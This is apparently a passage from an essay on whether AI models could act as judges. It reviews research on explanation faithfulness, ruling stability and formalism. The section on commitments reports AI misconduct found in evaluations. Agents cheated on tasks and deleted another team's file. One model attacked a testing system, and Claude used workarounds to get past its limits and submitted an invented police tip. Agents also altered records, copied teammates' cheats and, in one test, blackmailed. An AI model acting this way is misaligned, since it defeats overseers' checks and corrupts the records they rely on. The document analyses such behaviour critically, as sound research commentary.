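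However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight on and kill four men or making it swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, so the principle it cited could not have decided both cases. If Pell's machine did something similar, it might defend a strict reading of the sixty-night clause in her case and abandon it for a more appealing tenant.

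*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence that models can report what drives them. The researchers trained two older models on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character gave random weights to features like ceiling height, which the training examples never stated. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave figures that had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights they were actually using, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Training the models to report accurately raised this to about 0.75, even for characters whose weights had not appeared in that training. Versions of the models that had not been trained on the characters' choices showed almost no correlation, so common sense could not explain the result. However, the models were reporting preferences about things like flats and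 refrigerators, which are easier to express as five numbers than a judge's reasons are.

### Reasons people never had

Ebrahimi Afrouzi says we can only suspect that a human judge's published reasons are not the real basis of the ruling, but we know this of a machine judge. Psychologists have found evidence for that suspicion about people. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

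In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues got people to defend choices they had not made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how they showed participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead of the chosen one and asked the participant to explain the choice. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants reported the switch in only 13 per cent of these trials. In most of the others they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call the failure to notice the switch "choice blindness" and the invented explanation "confabulation".

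Later work sets limits on the effect. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale and then altered some ratings by three points. Participants missed about 41 per cent of the alterations. But when later told that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, they gave the false rating as their own in only 3 per cent of trials. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, conclude that people do this when their decision had a weak internal basis.

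A judge is better placed to know her reasons than someone choosing between two faces. Renner hears arguments from both sides before she decides, and writing an opinion may show her that it doesn't work. If someone handed her an order evicting Pell after she had ruled the other way, she would surely notice. So although the experiments show that sincerity and fluency are poor evidence of a rationale in people as well as in machines, they don't show that judges usually invent their reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that people should be modest about their ability to reason, but he thinks experience shows that they can tell much better outcomes from much worse ones.

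He is less sure how to answer the objection that juries give no reasons. He suggests that jurors decide questions of fact, for which correlations may be enough, or that each juror has reasons even if the jury has none. If the first suggestion is right, a machine might find facts as a jury does. It could then decide whether Pell went home in the sixth week, but not how the law should treat her absence.

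### Hungry judges

The most famous evidence that judges rule for reasons they don't state is a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi cites. They examined more than 1,000 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to almost none at the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after the judges had stopped for food, though no judge gave the approach of a meal break as a reason for refusing parole.

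Critics soon questioned whether hunger or fatigue was responsible. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed with simulations that sensible planning could produce part of the pattern. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would leave more refusals for the end of the session. Hunger may still have had some effect, but the study is weak evidence for a large one. The legal scholar Konstantin Chatziathanasiou has warned against using it to argue for AI in courts, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi agrees that people should reconsider any automation plan that relies on it.

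Other research suggests smaller influences. *Heat and law enforcement* reports that on days with a mean temperature above 90°F (32°C), judges dismissed just under 5 per cent fewer cases and imposed about 6.5 per cent more confinement. If those estimates are right, weather affects some rulings even though no opinion mentions it. The judges may still have followed the law, since an outside influence can tip a close case after legal reasons have narrowed the possible outcomes. Likewise, a model that sometimes follows a planted hint may still be guided by legal reasons.

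### Tests for both kinds of judge

Suppose the machine rules for Pell on the stated ground that a landlord may not gain from an absence it caused. Testers could run the case again with a bus that belonged to a private company. If the machine still ruled for her but now cited her nineteen years in the flat, they would have reason to doubt that the first opinion gave its real ground. One such result would not be proof, because a judge can have two sufficient reasons and mention only one, so testers would need many cases. They could also change details that should not matter, such as Pell's surname. If they could identify the internal features that represent the landlord's fault, they could suppress them, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the features for Texas, and see whether the ruling changed.

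Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view would gain support if changing or suppressing the norm made little difference to the machine's rulings while irrelevant details often changed them. That support would be stronger if this remained true of the strongest models after developers had trained them to reason faithfully. The functionalist's view would gain support if the rulings followed the stated norm in new kinds of case, and if suppressing that norm inside the network changed them as a lawyer would expect. The ruling should also change when the city's lawyer shows that the norm does not apply, since argument can defeat a reason. So far, the evidence shows premises at work inside a network and explanations that are partly informative, but also many cases where the stated ground was not the real one.

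If Ebrahimi Afrouzi insisted that a machine which passed every test would still be ruling by correlation, no experiment could count for or against his view, so the failures of present models would not support it. He would then have to explain what Renner's reasons do that the machine's internal states do not, without appealing to consciousness, which he says his argument does not need.

Researchers should give the same altered cases to human judges, since nobody knows how closely their rulings would follow their stated reasons. Researchers would have to compare different groups of judges, because Renner cannot forget Pell's case and decide it again, as a machine can. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends checking written reasoning with this kind of controlled change before anyone relies on it as an explanation. A court could include the results of the machine's tests in its opinion.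 Pell could then see how the machine would have ruled if someone else had owned the bus, whereas Renner could only tell Pell how she thinks she would have ruled.

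## Do trained systems hold to their commitments?

A machine could give its real reason for ruling in Dora Pell's favor and then abandon that reason a week later. Under the functional definition, a committed machine must also treat its breaches as errors, correct them, resist temptation, change its norms only for reasons and answer to the people it affects. Most of the evidence on current systems comes from software and security tasks, where cheating is easier to define than in a courtroom.

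### The same question twenty times

A judge who has settled on a reading of the law should not abandon it without a reason. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested a simple version of this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They took 500 American federal appeals in which the three judges had split two to one. An AI system condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that the models being tested would not recognise it. The researchers then asked each of three models 20 times which side should win each case, using settings meant to remove randomness, and called a model unstable on a case if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

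Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was given, although its randomness setting was fixed at a high level. The models were mostly unstable on different questions, so the cases were not the only cause of the instability.

A legal expert compared contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In a commercial speech case, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question varied between runs. The human judges had split in roughly the same way. A model that gives different answers in such a case may still be following the law each time, but it fails to treat like cases alike. Two tenants with identical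 files could get different rulings, possibly because different servers handled their requests, one of the explanations Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest. They compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who tossed a coin in a custody case and lost his office. The comparison is a little harsh, since the models did weigh the arguments.

Newer models do better on at least one kind of question. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 several versions of a dispute about which state's law governed a road accident. It chose the legally correct law every time and was therefore perfectly consistent, as was Gemini 3 Pro. The 61 federal judges who had taken the same test followed the law 52 per cent of the time. But the experiment was designed to have a correct answer, and the models may be less consistent on the cases that split appeal panels, which often have two defensible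 answers.

Consistency is also easy to fake. A city could save the machine's first answer to each question and print it each time the question came up again, which would make the rulings stable without committing the machine to anything. Measuring the instability would be more useful to a court. If 20 runs of Pell's case came out 11 to 9, the court would know the case was close and could send it to Judge Renner.

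### Temptation

AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, can often pass an automatic check without doing the work properly, which engineers call reward hacking. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in storage it shared with another team. The agent deleted a large file that the other team was still using and finished without filing a report.

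| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly lie between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too wide to be chance, however, and Google's models alone included rates of 8.0 and 62.8 per cent, so it makes little sense to ask whether machines in general resist temptation. Even the best rate, 0.8 per cent, would matter in a court, because a machine deciding 10,000 tenancy cases at that rate would take a shortcut in 80 of them. Nobody knows, though, whether rates measured on computer chores would carry over to judging.

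Models cheat more persistently on harder tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gave models hacking exercises that required them to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that was not the target. In one case, the testers had mistakenly set up an exercise that no one could solve. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to break into AISI's own testing system. A judge in a comparable position, with no admissible evidence on the point she must decide, is supposed to say so and rule on who bears the burden of proof.

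AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how much it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. If so, a city cannot rely on buying a more capable model to solve the problem.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tests whether telling models not to cheat is enough to stop them, using 22 models and 23 security tasks. One version of the instructions told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to look up the answer. A stricter version listed the forbidden acts and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system itself.

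It is hard to tell from this why the rate fell. The stricter instructions made the rule clearer, which would help a system committed to following it. They also added a penalty, which would restrain a system like the imaginary Judge Voss, who behaves well only when he might get caught. An experiment could separate the two effects by clarifying the rule for one group and adding the penalty only for the other.

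Some of this conduct has reached real institutions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude, during tests and internal work, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got past restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the form was an invented tip to the police and that Anthropic responded by cutting off web access in its internal tests. That was a sensible precaution, but it restrains Claude from outside rather than relying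 on Claude to hold to its commitments.

A workaround breaks a commitment only if the model took the limit as a rule. Using a link shortener to get around a limit may look to a model like ordinary ingenuity, of the kind its users usually reward. Cases in which a model recognised the rule are more revealing.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

AISI looked for such cases in the models' working text and found some in which a model wrote out the question of whether an act counted as cheating and then went ahead. The technology news site The Decoder describes two patterns in the published extracts. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden acts and carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. In a separate investigation of security incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets might be real. Claude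 Mythos 5 still attacked them while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

People do this too, and philosophers call it weakness of will. The functional definition allows for lapses that the agent recognises and corrects, so the important evidence is how models respond after they cheat.

When AISI asked the systems whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden, they did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the act but said it was permitted. Some of these answers may reflect real misunderstanding, as when a clerk thinks an inspector's private note is part of the file. But Pell could not tell a misunderstanding from an excuse, and a judge who so often misunderstands the rule against secret evidence should not be hearing cases.

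The findings on concealment are mixed. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions in the security incidents, and that in some cases it tried to stop the task. But in case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026, agents altered records, hid a change to a program and mislabelled a transcript. For a court, a machine that tampers with the record is worse than one that breaks a rule openly, because an appeal depends on an accurate record.

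When a model explains in an interview why fair procedure matters, it shows only that it understands the norm. GPT-5.2, for example, cited a principle in the case of the swerving car but did not follow it in its next choice. A city choosing a machine should give little weight to its answers about ethics and much more to records of what it did when a rule blocked what it was trying to do.

### Copying a teammate

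The definition also requires a system to revise its norms only for reasons. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that test something close to this, with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after they saw a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it also cheated.

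When Vaid changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat marked "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. These agents could not argue that they had learned something about the rules, as they might after seeing an accepted cheat, which is at least some evidence of what the rules allow. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing.

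An agent that takes its standards from whoever worked on the file before it is like Harriet Smith in *Emma*. Kantians call this heteronomy. Human judges can do the same, since a newcomer to a careless court soon learns what her colleagues let pass. But the finding undermines one safeguard. A city might appoint several machines to check one another, just as a country with many judges can hope that some of them will refuse to apply a wicked law. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Machines that can read one another's work may not be independent checks, and the city would do better to keep their files separate.

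### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Developers know that a list of prohibitions does not produce this kind of steadiness. Anthropic's answer is a long document, which it calls a constitution, that it uses to train Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains the conduct it wants instead of commanding it, because it thinks good values and judgment carry over to unforeseen situations better than unexplained rules. It hopes that Claude will examine these values and come to hold them as its own.

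Anthropic makes some exceptions to its reliance on Claude's judgment. It forbids a few actions outright, such as helping someone build a weapon capable of mass killing, even if Claude cannot answer an argument for them. For now, it also gives human oversight priority over Claude's wider ethical views. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not lie to the people who oversee it or sabotage their work. Similarly, Renner may stand aside from a case or resign over the sixty-night statute, but she may not forge the ward log to save Pell's flat.

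The fixed lines seem to conflict with the requirement that a committed agent revise its norms for reasons, but it would be odd to think Renner less honest because no argument could talk her into a bribe. She has good reason to suspect any argument for bribery, and a system that talks to millions of people, some of them trying to trick it, has even more reason to suspect arguments for crossing its fixed lines. The priority on oversight is harder to reconcile with Kant. An agent that defers to its maker even when convinced the maker is wrong has given up part of its self-government, although judges do the same when they follow a higher court.

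### Commitment or only conformity?

Training on a text affects a model's conduct. In earlier tests, Claude resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced this to internet writing that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way. If such writing can lead a model to blackmail, a text about a conscientious machine can presumably lead it to behave better.

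But if this explanation is right, a model can behave well without being committed to behaving well. A model that blackmails because machines in stories do has not weighed honesty and rejected it. Likewise, a model that is honest because a character called Claude is honest has not adopted honesty for a reason. Both could be playing a part. If the constitution works only by giving the model a better part to play, it produces conformity rather than commitment.

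The parity objection from upbringing applies here too, since people also start by imitating others and can later make what they copied their own. Anthropic's training methods don't rule this out for Claude, but it is hard to tell whether it has happened. Claude's agreement with the constitution is poor evidence, as Anthropic concedes in the document, because training on the text would tend to produce agreement whether or not the text was good.

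Good behaviour in tests is better evidence, though it has limits too. OpenAI warns in an addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside findings that the model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. The cheating experiments at least tempted models to cheat, and on that evidence most current models conform to many norms some of the time. A few now nearly always follow the rules of ordinary tasks, and this could be the beginning of commitment. But a low cheating rate on 25 scenarios cannot show why a model behaves well, and Vaid's agents also rarely cheated until other agents were present.

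### Can a replaced model owe anything?

Even a fully committed machine might not last long. The preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* calls this the versioning problem and makes it the centre of its case against judicial AI. The argument has four steps.

1. A judge owes the parties something, and an obligation of this kind needs someone who persists to bear it.
2. A human judge persists. The conscience behind her ruling is the one that she formed over decades and will still have at the appeal.
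3. A developer may retrain or replace a model between the ruling and the appeal.
4. Nobody is then left to bear the obligation. "You cannot bind a ghost."

The preprint supports the first step with legal history. In medieval England, a landowner could transfer land to a friend, the feoffee to uses, who promised to hold it for someone else's benefit. The ordinary courts treated the friend as the owner, but the Court of Chancery made him keep his promise because it held him answerable in conscience. According to the preprint, his own conscience bound him, not an office he held.

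Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a related reason to care about persistence, although they are far more open to the idea of artificial persons. For Rawls, a person exercises her sense of justice over a complete life. They think a copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might have experiences, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

Courts and companies show that the first step is too strong. A bank still owes its depositors their money after every director who took it has left. A court's judgment binds the parties after the judge retires, and if Renner died the day after ruling, Pell's appeal would go ahead on the written record. The experiment that Posner and Saran repeated depends on this continuity. The judges in it had to imagine replacing a Judge Simmons, who had stepped down because of his health after writing his findings of fact, and to carry on from those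 findings. In the law of trusts, which grew out of the Chancery cases, a company can now be a trustee, and a new trustee takes over the duties of the old one.

So if a model were replaced, the court would still owe Pell a lawful ruling, as it does now. Two parts of the argument still hold despite this reply.

The first concerns grave and irreversible harm, which the preprint stresses. A man whom Renner wrongly sent to prison may want her to face what she did. Her successor can apologise on the court's behalf but cannot admit the mistake as their own. A model that has been replaced cannot admit its mistake either. The difference is one of degree, since human judges also retire and die, but most judges outlast the appeals from their rulings, while a model may be out of date within months.

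The second concerns how institutions keep their commitments. A bank pays its old debts because the people who now run it accept them as the bank's debts. A new judge reads the earlier rulings, swears to apply the same law and explains herself when she departs from it. Colleagues who have served for years will notice if she does not. A developer can replace every copy of a model in one night, leaving no long-serving judge to notice a change. If the new model only produces whatever its training makes likely, no one in the court has taken over the old model's commitments. The comparison with institutions therefore supports using a machine judge only if its successors can be committed, or if people who are committed remain in the court.

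A city could deal with much of this by contract. It could forbid the supplier to change the model that decided Pell's case until her time to appeal had run out, and keep a copy afterwards. It could run each new version on the old cases before using it, and have an official explain every result that changed. An appeal court could then test the preserved copy, whereas Renner's views may have changed by the time of the appeal. The law allows a judge to change her views if she gives reasons.

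## How machines and human judges rule when law and justice diverge

A contract with a supplier can keep a machine's rulings steady, but it does not show how the machine will rule when a statute leads to a result that almost everyone thinks unfair, as in Dora Pell's case. Formalists and realists disagree about how a judge would handle such a case. To compare machines with people on this point, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave language models the realistic cases that American federal judges had decided in two experiments.

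### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The original defendant, Momčilo Perišić, had headed the Yugoslav army's general staff and supported the Bosnian Serb army, which attacked Muslim civilians. The tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. Its appeal judges acquitted him in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

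The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant. Under one precedent, aiding and abetting did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction. Under the other it did, which supported reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a fictional Croat who regretted the violence and helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a fictional Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A man's conduct after a war has no obvious bearing on what the crime requires, so a formalist would follow the precedent and ignore the difference between the two men. Law professors surveyed predicted that the precedent would have the stronger effect.

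In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each of the four versions of the case 25 times to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. They compared its rulings with those of 31 judges and of 91 law students who had decided the same appeal in a later experiment. The table shows roughly how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report between groups.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Law students | Federal judges |
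|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Conviction | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Conviction | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversal | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversal | 72% | 61% | 88% |

GPT-4o and the students were influenced by the precedent but not by who the defendant was. The judges were influenced by the defendant instead, and most of them overturned Horvat's conviction even when the precedent supported it.

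However, nearly all of the judges' sympathy appears in the first row. When the precedent supported reversal, they treated the two men almost alike. They also upheld Horvat's conviction about twice as often when the precedent was against it as when the precedent supported it, which neither formalism nor sympathy explains. Posner and Saran suspect that the small number of judges produced this oddity, which is a reason not to put much weight on the judges' other results. GPT-4o also departed from strict formalism. It upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent supported overturning, perhaps because it had learned that appeal courts usually uphold convictions. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so departing from it broke no rule.

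None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They mostly wrote about the law, though only 61 per cent of them referred to precedent, compared with 99 per cent of GPT-4o's opinions. Three judges voted to reverse after writing reasons for upholding the conviction, possibly because of the time limit. GPT-4o's decisions never contradicted its reasons in this way.

### Asking GPT-4o to be a realist

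Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy, the model mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed that work as irrelevant. When they asked it how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes for the conviction in every version of the case.

Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would overturn it and one would fail to decide. So it could describe how a less formalist judge might rule, but when told to adopt each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a realist, it gave policy reasons for the rule in the precedent and then applied it.

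Only one of Posner and Saran's instructions made GPT-4o's answers depend on the defendant's character. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, it agreed with Horvat's conviction more often than with Vuković's. The human judges were harder on Vuković, so the effect ran in the opposite direction, although Posner and Saran think it made GPT-4o more like a human judge.

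They suggest that GPT-4o had absorbed an "official story" about judging. Judges' opinions and school textbooks both describe judges as applying the law, so a model trained on them will learn little about the influence of sympathy. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, training a model on judges' opinions is a poor way to make it rule as judges do.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models and settings. In 12 of these tests the rulings were closer to the students' than to the judges', and GPT-4.1 produced both exceptions. A few models did favour the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may have missed the details about his character because it was given summaries of the longest documents. But they also report that those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

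They conclude that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it ruled like students and few people think students judge better than professionals. The argument is weak here, because experience may teach a judge when to depart from a precedent but may also make her readier to trust her feelings, and the experiment cannot separate the two. A lawyer could perhaps have argued that Horvat's remorse cast doubt on his criminal intent, but no judge did. Any judge who reversed because of his remorse therefore did not give his victims the real reason.

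### A car crash and a damages cap

The second case is more ordinary. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute about a car accident. Beatrice Parker is severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has valued her pain, scars and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would recover all of it, and Rodgers would have to pay roughly half himself. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

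The experimenters varied three features of the case, each with two versions, which gave eight combinations. This is called a 2×2×2 design.

- **The court.** Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which judges apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident.
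- **The place.** Either the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- **The people.** Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic. For example, one might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

A judge who followed the law would therefore apply the cap in half of the combinations, whoever the parties were. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each combination 25 times, or 200 times in all. The table leaves out the parties' characters, which made no significant difference to GPT-5 or to the judges.

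| Court | Accident in | Parties lived in | What the law called for | Judges who applied the cap | GPT-5 runs that applied the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | No cap | 1 of 8 | 0 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | No cap | 9 of 25 | 0 of 50 |

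GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while the judges followed it in 52 per cent of theirs. The law called for the cap in 46 per cent of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31 per cent. They followed the law more often under the rule (10 of 13 cases) than under the standard (22 of 48).

So few judges worked under the Wyoming rule that this difference could be due to chance. Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported fairly strong evidence in a draft that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the published version they found "at best weak evidence" of this or of any influence of the law.

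The comparison is also less equal than it looks from the totals. The judges had less than an hour and no clerks or colleagues to consult. The 200 runs came from one model, so they measure how consistently GPT-5 answers, not how 200 different machine judges would rule. Still, the result does not seem to depend on the wording of the instructions, since GPT-5 gave the same answers when Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment.

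Other models varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92 per cent of runs, GPT-4o in 90 per cent, o4-mini in 79 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in 75 per cent. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 followed the law only half the time, slightly less often than the judges. GPT-4.1 did so because it always followed the standard and never the rule. It seems to have applied the law of the parties' home state whatever the court's own law required.

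GPT-4o and the two Llama models also avoided the cap, as the judges did. In all 21 of its errors, GPT-4o chose Nebraska law when the South Dakota standard called for the cap, and in seven of them it cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason. So formalism is not built into every language model. The stronger models in this experiment were more formalist, but a city could not assume that the next one would be, because developers can train models to rule differently.

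### Did the judges just make mistakes?

The judges may have departed from the law by mistake. The South Dakota standard depends on where the parties lived at the time of the accident. Rodgers moved to the court's own state afterward, and many judges wrote that the two parties lived in different states and so had no common home. Posner and Saran found this mistake in 14 of the 26 rulings that departed from the standard.

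If the departures were errors, they have little to do with conscience in the sense of a judge's objection to an unjust law. They relate to a more modest duty Kant described, which is to check before acting that one has not overlooked anything one knows. A judge who misread the date would presumably be embarrassed and want to correct her ruling, and a litigant would have good reason to want GPT-5 to check the ruling.

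Some judges may have made this mistake because it led to the result they preferred, though. Of the 23 judges who should have applied the cap under the standard, nine made the mistake and awarded Parker everything. Of the 25 who should not have applied it, five made the mistake and cut her award. If carelessness were the only cause, the two error rates should be about equal. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but a judge who dislikes a result may well look less hard for the flaw in an argument against it, out of the self-love that Kant cast as the defence advocate in his inner court.

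### Was there one right answer?

Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard settled the case. The standard comes from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American law on choosing between the laws of different states. Judges applying it consider where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centred. According to a comment in the Restatement, a home state that the parties share is "likely" to have the most significant relationship to the question of damages, but judges are not required to reach that conclusion.

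The precedents support the same result but don't settle the question. South Dakota's supreme court had applied the law of the parties' shared home state in two cases, one about a bus passenger who fell in Missouri and the other about a defamatory letter between two Nebraskans. But the opposing lawyer could argue that the events in those cases were spread over several states, while here the crash and the injuries all happened in one. He could also cite a Hawaii court that applied Hawaii law when a New York couple had an accident there, partly because they had insured the car through a local rental agency.

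One judge reasoned this way, listing the links to Kansas, including the crash, the rental car and Parker's medical treatment, and calling the shared home in Nebraska "trivial" by comparison. Posner and Saran offer this opinion as an example of judgment that the standard may permit. But the judge also suggests that Rodgers was living in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, which Posner and Saran class as a factual error in their appendix.

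If the standard left judges a choice, the 52 per cent figure makes them look more lawless than they were. GPT-5's perfect score under the standard would then measure how well it agreed with Klerman and Spamann rather than how well it followed South Dakota law. Only the Wyoming cases would clearly test obedience, and the judges passed that test 10 times out of 13.

This reading gives conscience a place inside the law. A judge who has to decide which links matter most cannot look up the answer, and she can weigh them honestly or dishonestly. A legal conscience would make her ask whether she would weigh them the same way if the cap favoured the other party. The results don't show whether GPT-5 did any such weighing. The GPT-5 opinion that Posner and Saran reproduce gives reasons why the place of the crash mattered less and distinguishes the Hawaii case, so it at least addresses the other side's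 argument. But GPT-5 may have treated a likely answer as a fixed rule. Researchers could test this by changing the facts so that more and more of the parties' lives took place in the state where the accident happened, and checking whether GPT-5 ever changed its answer.

### Were the judges doing justice?

The judges may also have avoided the cap because they thought it unjust. The file described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and the cap would have cost her half a million dollars. Fourteen American state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and Kansas's did so in 2019, after the judges took part in the experiment. Many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap, which Klerman and Spamann had not expected.

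The judges were no kinder to Parker when she was the paramedic than when she was the drug dealer, so they were not acting out of sympathy for her. They may have been applying a principle of justice, that anyone with such injuries should receive full compensation.

But aversion to the cap cannot be the whole explanation. Judges applied the cap in 9 of the 28 cases where the law called for it and in 10 of the 33 where it did not. Those ten judges denied Parker $500,000 that she was owed under the law as the experimenters read it. Some judges may have helped her out of a sense of justice, but others ruled against her for a different reason, probably the mistake about where the parties lived.

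How the judges avoided the cap matters as much to the question of conscience as why they did. Under the Wyoming rule, two of the five judges who should have applied the cap refused, and both wrote that a public policy exception allowed this. An opposing lawyer could attack that argument, and an appeal court could reject it. Under the South Dakota standard, 17 judges escaped the cap and none of them mentioned it. If they were acting on conscience, they did not say so and argued instead about where people lived. Romania's Constitutional Court said that a legal conscience forms only after the parties have contested the case, and nobody can contest a reason that the judge does not disclose. GPT-4o was more transparent than those 17 judges, since it cited the cap in a third of its errors.

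Posner and Saran suggest that departures like these may be useful. Judges who quietly soften harsh laws avoid absurd results and help keep the public's confidence, so a machine that never softened them could endanger the rule of law. The fugitive slave cases show how much harm strict obedience can do. But a damages cap is not comparable to slavery. An elected legislature had weighed the interests of victims against those of people like Rodgers, and decent people disagree about the result. A judge who thinks a cap unfair should set aside that private moral opinion unless she can turn it into a legal argument.

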